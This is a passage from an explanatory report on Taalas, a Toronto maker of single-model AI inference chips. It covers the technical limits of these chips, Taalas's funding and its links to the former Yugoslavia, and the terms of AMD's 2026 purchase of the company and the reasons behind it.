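which an ordinary server slot can handle easily. Time is a bigger problem. At that speed, a token has 83 microseconds to get through all the chips, or 2.8 microseconds for each chip and the transfer to the next. The HC1 needs about 1.8 microseconds for one layer of a much smaller model. At the same pace, R1's 61 layers would take 110 microseconds before any transfers, which limits the speed to about 9,000 tokens per second. The simulation must therefore assume that HC2 works faster, as Bajić said it would, or that the system produces more than one token per pass.

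R1 also suits Taalas's approach less well than Llama does, because it is a "mixture of experts" model that uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. A GPU system has to store all the weights but reads only those used for each token. Taalas would have to build all of them into chips, and about 95 percent would be idle for each token.

AI Central argues that a working multi-chip system would be the real proof of the concept, since running a small model on one chip avoids the hardest engineering problems. Kharya said that even models with trillions of weights would need only "few tens of chips". At 20 billion weights per chip, a model with one trillion weights would need 50 chips and one with two trillion would need 100, so the claim holds only for the smallest of these models.

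### From March to December 2026

In his launch essay, Bajić outlined plans for two more models that year. A mid-sized reasoning model, still on the first-generation platform, was due in the company's lab in spring and in its online service soon after. A frontier model on HC2 was to follow in winter.

The Next Platform instead described the first step as a version of Llama 3.1 with 20 billion weights by summer. Meta never released a Llama 3.1 model of that size, and 20 billion is the planned capacity of an HC2 chip, so the article probably mixed up the two steps.

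Taalas appears to have announced neither model by early December. When AMD agreed to buy the company in August, SiliconANGLE still called the HC1 its "first test chip" and said HC2 "targets" models of about 20 billion weights. xpu.pub mentioned only the Llama chip and wrote that a customer endorsement would help overcome doubts about the approach. SiliconANGLE, xpu.pub and Futurum named no customers.

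The spring model may have run privately in the laboratory, and AMD could have delayed or dropped the launch. Because the model has not appeared publicly, the two-month turnaround for new models has not been publicly tested.

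## Who financed Taalas, and what did Central and Eastern Europe contribute?

American investors appear to have provided nearly all of the $219 million that Taalas raised. Central and Eastern Europe (CEE), which here mostly means Serbia, Montenegro, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, contributed a little money through a fund in Belgrade. Its far more important contribution was people, including the three founders and an unknown number of their engineers. The founders built the company in Toronto, and there is no sign that Taalas or AMD has moved any of the work to Belgrade.

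### The $219 million

Taalas raised its money in three rounds. In a funding round, a private company creates new shares and sells them to investors at an agreed price, so existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of the company. Start-ups usually call the first round the seed round and the first big one after it Series A.

| Announced | Amount | Known investors |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $50 million, over two rounds | Pierre Lamond and Quiet Capital, which led both |
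| February 2026 | $169 million | Fidelity, Quiet Capital, Pierre Lamond, Fifth Quarter Ventures |

Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities* and ServerNews both give the same total. The names in the second row come from Kostanic, who lists them as examples, so there may have been others. Taalas came out of stealth in March 2024, meaning it stopped operating in secret. Pavlovic Latas mistakenly writes that it went public that month, but it never sold shares on a stock exchange.

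Hemmadi (2024), in *Toronto’s Taalas raises US$50M to build AI model-specific chips*, describes Quiet Capital as a San Francisco firm and Lamond as an emeritus partner at Eclipse, another venture capital firm. Lamond was born in France and worked at Fairchild Semiconductor, where many of Silicon Valley's early chip founders started out. In 1967 he joined the group that rebuilt National Semiconductor into a major manufacturer. He moved to the venture firm Sequoia Capital in 1981 and spent the following decades backing start-ups, including many chip companies.

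That experience is useful because chip start-ups take a long time to produce anything investors can test. Taalas's first investors had only a plan and the founders' record to judge. Lamond had worked on chips himself, so he could assess the plan better than most, and his support probably made it easier for others to take an odd idea seriously.

Lamond may also have known Ljubiša Bajić's work already. Eclipse had co-led Tenstorrent's 2017 round, although it isn't documented whether Lamond was personally involved. Fidelity led the 2021 round, so at least two of Taalas's American backers had some connection to Tenstorrent.

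Bajić's reputation seems to have made Taalas much easier to finance than Tenstorrent. Tenstorrent announced about $33 million in funding in its first four years, while Taalas announced $50 million seven months after its founding. The founders' record can't explain the whole difference, because ChatGPT had come out in between and given investors more reason to be interested in AI chips.

The early money was enough to pay for the HC1, which cost $30 million to develop. The $169 million arrived in the same month that Taalas launched the chip, and must have been mainly for the larger models that were supposed to follow. If the $30 million was nearly everything the company had spent, it had

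219 − 30 = $189 million

left at that point. This is a lot for about 25 employees, but not for the industry. Etched, a Californian company that also makes specialised inference chips, has raised more than $1 billion, The Logic reported.

### A small fund in Belgrade

Fifth Quarter Ventures, or 5QV, invests in young technology companies. According to Podim, a start-up conference in Slovenia, the fund is worth €20 million (about $21 million at the exchange rate in Kostanic's article) and looks for talent in Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Kosovo and Albania.

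Taalas was an unusual investment for it. StartupIntros, a directory of investors and not a strong source, lists AI, developer tools, open-source software, industrial technology and crypto as the fund's main interests, with no mention of chips. Tech.eu's *Fifth Quarter Ventures* records three other deals, all in 2025:

- **Nextesy**, in Switzerland, which raised €3.5 million
- **.wasp**, in Croatia, which raised €3.3 million
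- **GlycanAge**, in the United Kingdom, which raised €7.4 million

These are the totals for each round, so 5QV's own share was smaller. Even the largest round was about a twentieth the size of Taalas's last one. None of the three companies is in the six countries on Podim's list, so the fund was willing to invest elsewhere. Tech.eu's record omits Taalas, so it is incomplete.

The fund's connection to Taalas came through one of its partners, Tihomir Bajić. No account describes him as a relative of Ljubiša or Lejla. Kostanic reports that he met Ljubiša in 2020 through Serbian Entrepreneurs, when Ljubiša was running Tenstorrent.

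Tihomir had founded Serbian Entrepreneurs, a worldwide network in which people with start-up experience help newer founders. His speaker's biography at Podim lists a computer science degree from the University of Toronto, in the city where Taalas later opened, and early engineering jobs at three start-ups that later had exits of more than $100 million. He also co-founded the Long-Term Stock Exchange, an American exchange, with Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup*. The "Belgrade" investor thus had as much experience in North America as many American investors.

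Ljubiša began exploring the idea for Taalas in 2023 and told Tihomir about it early on. Tihomir couldn't know whether the chip would work, but he told Kostanic his view was that if the approach was possible, "this is the best team in the world to make it happen".

### Which round did the fund join?

5QV took part in the $169 million round in February 2026, but it probably first invested earlier. Kostanic reports that the fund wasn't operating in time for the seed round and that Taalas reopened the round, apparently to let 5QV in. Reopening a round means selling more shares after it has closed, usually on the original terms.

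Pavlovic Latas, citing the same interview, adds that the fund invested while the key technology was still on paper and before the first chip's capabilities had been demonstrated. That can't have been in February 2026, when Taalas had a working HC1 and was about to let the public try it. The two accounts are easiest to reconcile if Taalas reopened its seed round for 5QV before the chip came back from the factory.

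According to StartupIntros, the fund was founded in 2023, the same year as Taalas. A new fund typically needs months to collect commitments from its own investors before it can invest, so it could easily have missed a seed round that year. The fund's first deal recorded by Tech.eu is from February 2025. A reasonable guess is that it invested in Taalas in 2024 or early 2025, but no date is on record.

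The round matters because early shares are usually much cheaper. Suppose that an investor puts in $1 million. If the company is worth $50 million after the round, the investor owns

1 ÷ 50 = 2 percent

and if it is worth $1 billion, only

1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 percent

These valuations are invented because Taalas's own appear to be undisclosed. Later rounds would also dilute the early investor's 2 percent, but probably by far less than a factor of 20. If 5QV invested at the seed price, Taalas did it a considerable favour.

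The fund's stake is also undisclosed, although its size sets a limit. If 5QV had put its entire $21 million into Taalas, it would have supplied

21 ÷ 219 ≈ 10 percent

of the money. Funds spread their risk, so the true share was almost certainly much lower. A tenth of the fund, already a large amount for one company, would have been about 1 percent of what Taalas raised. The main exception would be if 5QV had collected extra money from its backers just for this deal, as small funds sometimes do.

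5QV's money can't have made much difference to whether Taalas succeeded, but the investment could transform the fund. At a sale price of about $2.9 billion, some of it conditional, each 1 percent of Taalas would be worth up to $29 million, more than the whole fund.

### The only European fund?

Kostanic calls 5QV the only European fund that invested in Taalas. The interview's headline reads "Sole European Investor", which is broader because it also rules out individuals. *AMD za 2,9 milijardi dolara kupio Taalas* (2026), on the Serbian business site Biznis.rs, goes further and calls the Belgrade fund the only investor from outside the United States.

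"Only European fund" is the most believable version. Tihomir Bajić would probably know which other funds took part, though being the only European one is good publicity for his own fund. The other known investors are all American, including Lamond, who has spent his investing career in California.

Verifying the claim about non-American investors would require a complete list of shareholders, which Taalas doesn't seem to have published. Start-ups often take small, unannounced investments from individuals, and a Toronto company could easily have some from Canadians. The founders live in Canada and presumably owned a large part of the company, although people don't usually count founders as investors.

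No Canadian fund appears among Taalas's known backers, which is striking because some Canadian investors did back a competitor making this kind of chip. The Logic lists Toronto's Radical Ventures and Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, among the investors in Etched.

CEE could hardly have financed Taalas by itself. *Novi fond od 30 miliona dolara cilja startapove iz Srbije i regiona* (2026), a Bloomberg Adria article, reports that Serbian start-ups attracted almost $44 million in all of 2025. Taalas's last round was nearly four times as large. The article also reports that Forty.5 Ventures, another investor with an office in Belgrade, has closed its first fund at $30 million. If Forty.5 and 5QV had put all their money into one company, they could just about have matched the $50 million that Taalas raised before it had a chip.

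### How many of the engineers came from the region?

The region's contribution to the staff is harder to measure. Index.hr says a significant part of Taalas's team of about thirty comes from the former Yugoslavia. *AMD preuzeo Taalas za $2,9 milijardi* (2026), from the technology site Netokracija, says only that part of the team does.

Neither gives a count, and there doesn't seem to be a public one. In a team of thirty, the three founders alone would make up a tenth, and "a significant part" could mean eight people or twenty.

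The phrase "comes from" is also ambiguous. It could describe an engineer who trained in Belgrade and moved to Canada for work, or one who arrived as a small child and went to school in Toronto. Many people left Yugoslavia for Canada during the wars of the 1990s, so a Toronto company could have both kinds. Only the first would be evidence that the region's universities helped produce the HC1. It is unclear which description fits even the founders, because their education is undocumented.

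The Next Platform reported that many of the engineers had worked together for over 20 years, since before AMD bought ATI. Their oldest working relationships therefore probably began at ATI or another chip company around Toronto, wherever the engineers were born. A shared background may have helped the founders recruit people they knew and trusted, but a shared employer would have done the same.

### Tenstorrent's office in Belgrade

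Ljubiša Bajić's first company, Tenstorrent, announced a development office in Belgrade in 2022, while he was still chief executive. Pavlovic Latas cites Netokracija for this.

Tihomir Bajić told Kostanic that he had encouraged Ljubiša to open it. The timing fits, since the two men had met two years earlier. But Tihomir has an interest in telling the story this way. He founded a network to help Serbian start-ups and now runs a fund that depends on the region's reputation for talent. He was also describing his own influence after a very successful sale.

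Tenstorrent had ordinary business reasons to open a new office. It was growing fast, and it opened one in Bangalore too. Tihomir's advice could have affected which city the company chose without being the reason it expanded.

The office may have given Belgrade engineers experience with AI chips, but it stayed with Tenstorrent when Ljubiša left in 2023, so AMD didn't acquire it with Taalas. Some of the former Tenstorrent employees at Taalas may have worked in Belgrade, though no account identifies any.

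### Is Belgrade becoming an AI chip centre?

Index.hr calls Taalas a Canadian company and places its founders in Toronto. The article does not support its headline, that Belgrade is becoming an AI centre, because it describes no project, office or investment there.

A better argument for the claim, though unrelated to Taalas, is that at least two companies that design AI chips have had engineers in Belgrade. Tenstorrent has had an office there, and AMD opened an engineering centre in Serbia, with offices in Belgrade and Niš, about two years before it agreed to buy Taalas. TechPowerUp's *AMD Opens New Engineering Design Center in Serbia* quotes AMD's plans for the centre, which AMD set up through an agreement with HTEC, a technology services company.

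But AMD planned to fill its centre with software engineers, whose work includes ROCm, the software that lets programmers use AMD's GPUs for AI. TechPowerUp reported that the centre was part of a wider effort to catch up in software, for which AMD had recently tripled its number of software engineers. AI chips are of little use without such software, but writing it isn't the same as designing the chips, so it's a stretch to call Belgrade a centre of AI chip development on this basis.

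AMD hasn't announced that Serbian engineers will work on Taalas's technology. They could become involved later, since AMD wants to build systems that combine that technology with its Instinct GPUs, which use ROCm. For now, AMD's only stated engineering plans concern Canada, where the purchase would expand its engineering team, according to Oslobođenje.

### Is this the region's largest sale?

In *Američki gigant AMD za oko 2,9 milijardi dolara kupio kompaniju Taalas*, Nova.rs described the deal as the largest ever acquisition of a company whose founders come from the former Yugoslavia. Other outlets repeated the claim, which is probably true of technology start-ups but too broad as worded.

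| Company and founders | Buyer | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Valeant, originally ICN, founded in California by Belgrade-born Milan Panić | Biovail, 2010 | Over $3 billion |
| Taalas | AMD, 2026 | $2.9 billion, including up to $1.4 billion that is conditional |
| United Group, a telecoms and media company founded by Dragan Šolak | BC Partners, 2018 agreement for a majority stake | Reported valuation of €2.6 billion |
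| Outfit7, a Slovenian app developer founded by Samo and Iza Login | Chinese investors, 2017 | $1 billion |
| Nordeus, a Belgrade games developer | Take-Two, 2021 | Up to $378 million |

Valeant is the clearest counterexample. Panić had left long before the sale, and the company was half a century old, but neither fact disqualifies it under Nova.rs's wording. United Group is a less clear case. It was valued at roughly $3 billion at 2018 exchange rates, but BC Partners bought only a majority stake.

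Taalas's sale price is well above those of the other two technology start-ups in the table. This remains true even if AMD never pays the conditional part, because the remaining $1.5 billion or so is still more than Outfit7's price. Tenstorrent's $6.2 billion valuation is higher than Taalas's sale price, but nobody has bought Tenstorrent.

Nova.rs also placed the deal among the world's ten largest AI acquisitions of 2026, though that depends on what counts as an AI company and on whether the conditional payments are included. AMD announced a larger acquisition in September, when it said it would buy the AI firm World Labs for $8.2 billion, according to Oslobođenje.

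Other headlines confused the founders' origins with the company's. *Još jedan jednorog iz Srbije* (2026), in the Serbian magazine Nova ekonomija, called Taalas another unicorn (a start-up worth at least $1 billion) from Serbia. Bloomberg Adria called the deal the largest start-up acquisition "in the region". Taalas was neither from Serbia nor in the region. tportal's *Američki gigant povukao potez vrijedan milijarde* (2026) accurately described the sale as one of the biggest successes of technology founders from the area, a description that doesn't depend on how a start-up is defined.

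### "Our Canada-based team"

AMD's August announcement does not mention the former Yugoslavia. In it, Ljubiša Bajić speaks of "our Canada-based team", and AMD promises to keep and develop Canadian talent. AMD had reasons to emphasise Canada, since it was an American company buying a promising Canadian one and the purchase still needed regulatory approval. It could also point to its long record in the country. The Logic noted that AMD has had a major office there since the ATI purchase and has invested in Cohere and the quantum computer maker Xanadu.

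The description is still correct, because Taalas had its headquarters in Toronto, where all three founders had worked for AMD. The regional press sometimes reports these Canadian ties but draws a different conclusion from them. Glas Srpske, for example, reports that the deal will expand AMD's engineering capacity in Canada, but its headline is about "Balkan genes" at the heart of the AI revolution.

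The regional accounts are right that the founders' origins are part of the company's history. Ljubiša Bajić met his Belgrade investor through a network for Serbian entrepreneurs, and he had opened an office there at his previous company. AMD's statement leaves out his continuing connection with the region, which brought Taalas one small investor and perhaps some of its engineers. But most of the known money came from the United States, and the work took place in Toronto.

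## Why did the founders sell to AMD, and on what terms?

Ljubiša Bajić said joining AMD would give Taalas the scale, engineers and worldwide reach to move faster. AMD wanted specialised inference hardware to put beside its GPUs. It agreed to pay about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, but up to $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions that the news coverage doesn't describe.

### From agreement to completion

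On 6 August 2026, AMD announced that it had signed a binding agreement to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval. AMD did not disclose the price. SiliconANGLE reported that AMD's shares rose about 1.5 percent after the announcement, which is an ordinary day's movement for a chip company. The purchase was completed on 17 November.

Bajić explained the sale in one sentence of the August announcement, saying AMD would provide "the scale, engineering resources and global reach to accelerate our innovation". Press releases usually describe a sale favourably, but Taalas did lack all three. It had about 25 employees and a demonstration chip, and had not publicly named any customers. AMD had thousands of engineers, a long relationship with the manufacturer TSMC, and a sales force that dealt with data-centre operators.

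AMD is still a surprising place for Bajić to end up. He had left in 2016 partly because he wanted to build something more radical than a big company would easily allow. By 2026, though, Taalas had already done the radical part. What remained was more conventional work that a big company is better equipped to do: making a bigger chip, connecting dozens of them and persuading large customers to buy them.

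Vamsi Boppana, the senior vice president in charge of AMD's AI group, explained the purchase by saying that Taalas would strengthen AMD's range with "differentiated inference performance and efficiency". When the deal closed, he added that inference was changing quickly and that customers needed different hardware for different work, 박 reported.

### Is $2.9 billion the official price?

AMD put the deal at about $2.9 billion in the quarterly report it filed in November, according to 박, though that figure may not be final. It includes up to about $1.4 billion in contingent consideration, which leaves about $1.5 billion that AMD has to pay in any case.

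Kostanic gives the same amounts but calls the exact final price officially unconfirmed. Tech.eu's *AMD acquires AI chip startup Taalas for $2.9B* (2026), published the same day, has the figure in its headline without any such warning. Both can be right. AMD did publish a figure, so $2.9 billion isn't a rumour. But nobody can know the final price until the conditions have either succeeded or failed:

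final price ≈ $1.5 billion + whatever part of the $1.4 billion AMD ends up paying

If AMD pays half of the conditional money, for example, the total will be $2.2 billion. If the contract fixed the number of shares rather than their dollar value, the purchase price also changed with AMD's stock price until the deal closed. AMD probably filed the report about two weeks before closing, so its figure may have been an estimate.

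Almost half the price is conditional, but news reports on the filing don't give the conditions or the split between cash and shares. Buyers generally tie such payments to technical milestones, sales, or important employees staying for several years. If the money depends on a working HC2 (Taalas's planned second-generation chip), AMD was unwilling to pay in full for technology that Taalas had shown only on a small model. If it depends on the founders and engineers staying, AMD was mainly worried about losing them.

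Even the full price of $2.9 billion is modest for AMD. The company had revenue of $13.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, $8.5 billion of it from data centres, as Blackwood reported in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (2026). At that rate, AMD takes in the full price in about 20 days, although only part of that revenue is profit.

Taalas was nevertheless a much bigger purchase than most for AMD. In the first nine months of 2025, AMD spent $36 million on acquisitions, excluding one very large one, according to CRN's *AMD Paid $36M On Smaller Acquisitions This Year*. Taalas could cost 80 times that amount.

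### Thirteen times the money raised

Investors put $219 million into Taalas, so the price was

2,900 ÷ 219 ≈ 13 times

the money raised. Counting only the part that AMD must pay, it was

1,500 ÷ 219 ≈ 7 times

Neither figure is an investor's return, because the investors didn't own the whole company. The founders presumably kept a large share, and start-ups usually give employees shares or options. The investors also bought at different times, probably at very different prices.

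An example shows how much this matters. Taalas's valuations appear to be undisclosed, so suppose that the company was worth $200 million after its early rounds, which brought in $50 million, and $1 billion after the round of $169 million in February 2026. The early investors would have bought 25 percent. The February round would then have sold 16.9 percent of the company to new and existing investors, reducing the early stake to

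25 × (1 − 0.169) ≈ 20.8 percent

On these invented valuations, the investors would get back the following multiples of their money:

| | Invested | Share at the sale | If AMD pays $1.5 billion | If AMD pays $2.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rounds | $50 million | 20.8% | 6.2 times | 12 times |
| February 2026 | $169 million | 16.9% | 1.5 times | 2.9 times |
| All investors | $219 million | 37.7% | 2.6 times | 5 times |

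The February investors would do much worse than the early ones, but they waited only nine months for their money and took less risk, since the HC1 already worked. The figures in the last column may be too high, because part of the conditional money may be a reward for employees who stay, which the investors wouldn't receive.

### The founders' jobs at AMD

The founders' roles at AMD don't appear to be public. Before the sale, Ljubiša Bajić was chief executive of Taalas, Lejla Bajić was chief operating officer and Drago Ignjatović was chief technology officer, according to Scott's *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported in August that the Toronto team would join Boppana's group when the deal closed, and StorageReview describes the whole engineering organisation moving into AMD's AI group. The founders therefore probably work under Boppana, but it isn't clear whether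 any of them reports to him directly.

That same month, AMD bought the AI company World Labs for $8.2 billion and made its co-founder Fei-Fei Li, a well-known AI researcher, an executive vice president and chief scientist. Li reports directly to AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). The Taalas founders, by contrast, have at least one manager between them and Su, which fits the view that AMD bought Taalas to add one technology to its existing products.

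### What AMD plans to do with the technology

AMD says it will add Taalas's technology to its plans for future AI accelerators and build systems that combine it with Instinct GPUs. Those systems would also use AMD's EPYC processors, its ROCm software and Helios, its design for a whole rack of servers supplied as one product. AMD's August announcement doesn't name a Taalas-based product, launch date or AI model. It also doesn't mention HC2, so it is unclear whether AMD will finish that chip as Taalas planned.

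One plausible way to combine the two kinds of chip is speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and a large model checks them together. A Taalas chip could do the guessing while GPUs run the large model. Suppose the GPUs take 20 milliseconds to read the large model's weights once, which gives 50 tokens per second without guessing. If each of four guesses has an 80 percent chance of being right, each check produces an average of 3.4 tokens, as before.

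If Llama 3.1 8B makes the guesses on an Nvidia H200, at 230 tokens per second, four guesses take about 17.4 milliseconds. The user then receives

3.4 ÷ (0.0200 + 0.0174) ≈ 90 tokens per second

An HC1 would make the same four guesses in about 0.2 milliseconds, which gives

3.4 ÷ (0.0200 + 0.0002) ≈ 170 tokens per second

The HC1 runs the small model 74 times as fast as the H200, but it would not quite double the overall speed because the GPUs would still take 20 milliseconds. The advantage could be smaller still, since operators can also reduce the guessing time on a GPU by using a much smaller model.

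The HC1's heavily compressed weights make its answers worse, but in this arrangement the large model would reject every wrong guess, so mistakes would slow the output without lowering its quality. An older model could also stay useful for longer, as long as its guesses were still accurate. AMD hasn't said it plans to use Taalas's chips this way.

Futurum, by contrast, doubts that AMD will continue the HC1 line in its present form. It thinks AMD mainly bought Taalas's method of turning a trained model into a chip design, along with the people who developed it. The team could help large customers decide which parts of their work should stay programmable and which AMD should build into the hardware. AMD is already designing a version of its MI450 GPU around Meta's needs. Part of a future GPU might be fixed for one customer while the rest stayed programmable.

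That would be a sensible use of the team, but two of Futurum's arguments are weaker than they look. Futurum describes the founders as fluent in the instruction sets of AMD's GPUs, the basic commands those chips can carry out. But AMD didn't announce the Instinct line until December 2016, after Bajić had left, and he and Lejla Bajić are best documented as specialists in power management and systems. Futurum also writes that Taalas "proved" its design process could deliver a chip in two months, then lists the same figure among the claims that still need confirmation. Taalas has shown only one model in public, so the two-month figure is still unconfirmed.

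### The market for inference chips

By the time of the deal, the largest chip companies were already acquiring technology to make inference faster. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, which makes fast inference chips, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, and it presented the Groq 3 chip the following March. AMD had started earlier, in 2024, when it bought the Finnish AI developer Silo AI for $665 million and agreed to pay $4.9 billion for the server builder ZT Systems, as 권 wrote in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격* (2026). In 2025 it took on the team from Untether AI, a Toronto company that had been developing inference chips, and bought MK1, which makes inference software. AMD (2026) announced in June that it had bought MEXT, whose software helps data centres make better use of their memory. A month later, AMD agreed with Cerebras to put Cerebras's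 wafer-sized chips into AMD systems before the end of the year. AMD had the money to buy Taalas and a reason to want its chip, which was already working and was also designed to make inference faster.

Groq is the closest comparison, although its technology is less extreme. Groq also avoids HBM, but it keeps the weights in SRAM, so its chips can load a new model. The cost is space. Groq's original chip has about 230 megabytes of SRAM, so at one byte per weight, Llama 3.1 8B would need

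8,000 ÷ 230 ≈ 35 chips

while Taalas fits a more heavily compressed version on one. Nvidia's reported $20 billion is about seven times the most that AMD will pay for Taalas. That is understandable, because Groq already ran a commercial service with many different models when it made the deal.

The two deals also differ in structure. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, but Groq remained a separate company, whereas AMD bought Taalas itself. A trade-press report from August, reposted by Autobound, also described the deal as a true acquisition rather than an "acquihire", a purchase made mainly to hire a company's staff. AMD therefore owns Taalas's patents and designs and would keep them even if the founders left.

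### Could Taalas have stayed independent?

Taalas doesn't seem to have been short of money. It may have had as much as $189 million left after launching the HC1, enough to pay its small team for years.

Tenstorrent raised money in 2026 instead of selling to Intel or Qualcomm, which showed that independence was possible. Taalas might also have got a better price by waiting. Its next chip was due that winter, and running a large model successfully across many chips would have answered the biggest doubt about its approach.

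But selling chips in large numbers costs far more than designing one. Keller had learned at Tenstorrent that the biggest cloud companies wouldn't use a chip until they could buy a million of them. At about $4,000 per card, the figure implied by Taalas's own cost claims, a million cards would cost

1,000,000 × $4,000 = $4 billion

or about 21 times the most that Taalas could have had in the bank. Large customers sometimes pay in advance, and Taalas could have started with smaller ones. Either way, customers would have had to trust a company with 25 employees to deliver the cards and support them for years.

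Taalas also had to get a model's weights, and permission to use them, before it could make a chip. Tenstorrent didn't have this problem because buyers of programmable chips choose the model later. Meta publishes Llama's weights, but the companies behind many leading models keep theirs secret. AMD already works closely with Meta and can approach other developers as a major supplier. A start-up would find it harder to persuade them to hand over their most valuable files.

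The choice also depends on how likely the next chip was to succeed. Suppose that Taalas had a one-in-four chance of becoming a major chip company and would otherwise have been worth nothing. To match the $1.5 billion that AMD will pay in any case, success would have had to be worth at least

1.5 ÷ 0.25 = $6 billion

That is close to $6.2 billion, Tenstorrent's valuation ten years after its founding. At even odds, $3 billion would have been enough. These odds are invented, and a failed Taalas would still have had some valuable patents and engineers. But the founders owned shares in one company with one unproven idea, so they had good reason to accept a smaller, more certain amount. If the contingent payments depend on technical success, the founders also kept part of the gain from proving the idea.

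Taalas was the latest in a growing list of promising young Canadian chip companies to sell to larger American ones, as McLauchlan wrote in *America loves Canadian chips* (2026).

### The sceptics, and AMD's bet on GPUs

The main doubt about the purchase is that a single-model chip may lose its value when a better model comes out, a concern Nexithon Technologies raised about the HC1. Futurum thinks the speed of Taalas's design process matters more than the life of any one chip, but that argument depends on the two-month claim being true.

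Su, AMD's chief executive, set out the company's position in July, before it announced the deal. She said no single chip suited every job, but she expected GPUs to remain most of the AI chip market because they can adapt to new models, 권 reported. She broadly agrees with the sceptics about most AI work, and is betting only that some customers will run the same model heavily enough, and for long enough, to justify a chip of its own.

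If customers rejected single-model chips, an independent Taalas would have little to sell. AMD would still have its GPUs, and the Cerebras partnership gives it another way to offer very fast inference, on chips that can load new models. This makes the purchase less risky for AMD, but it also means AMD could drop single-model chips without much damage to the rest of its business.
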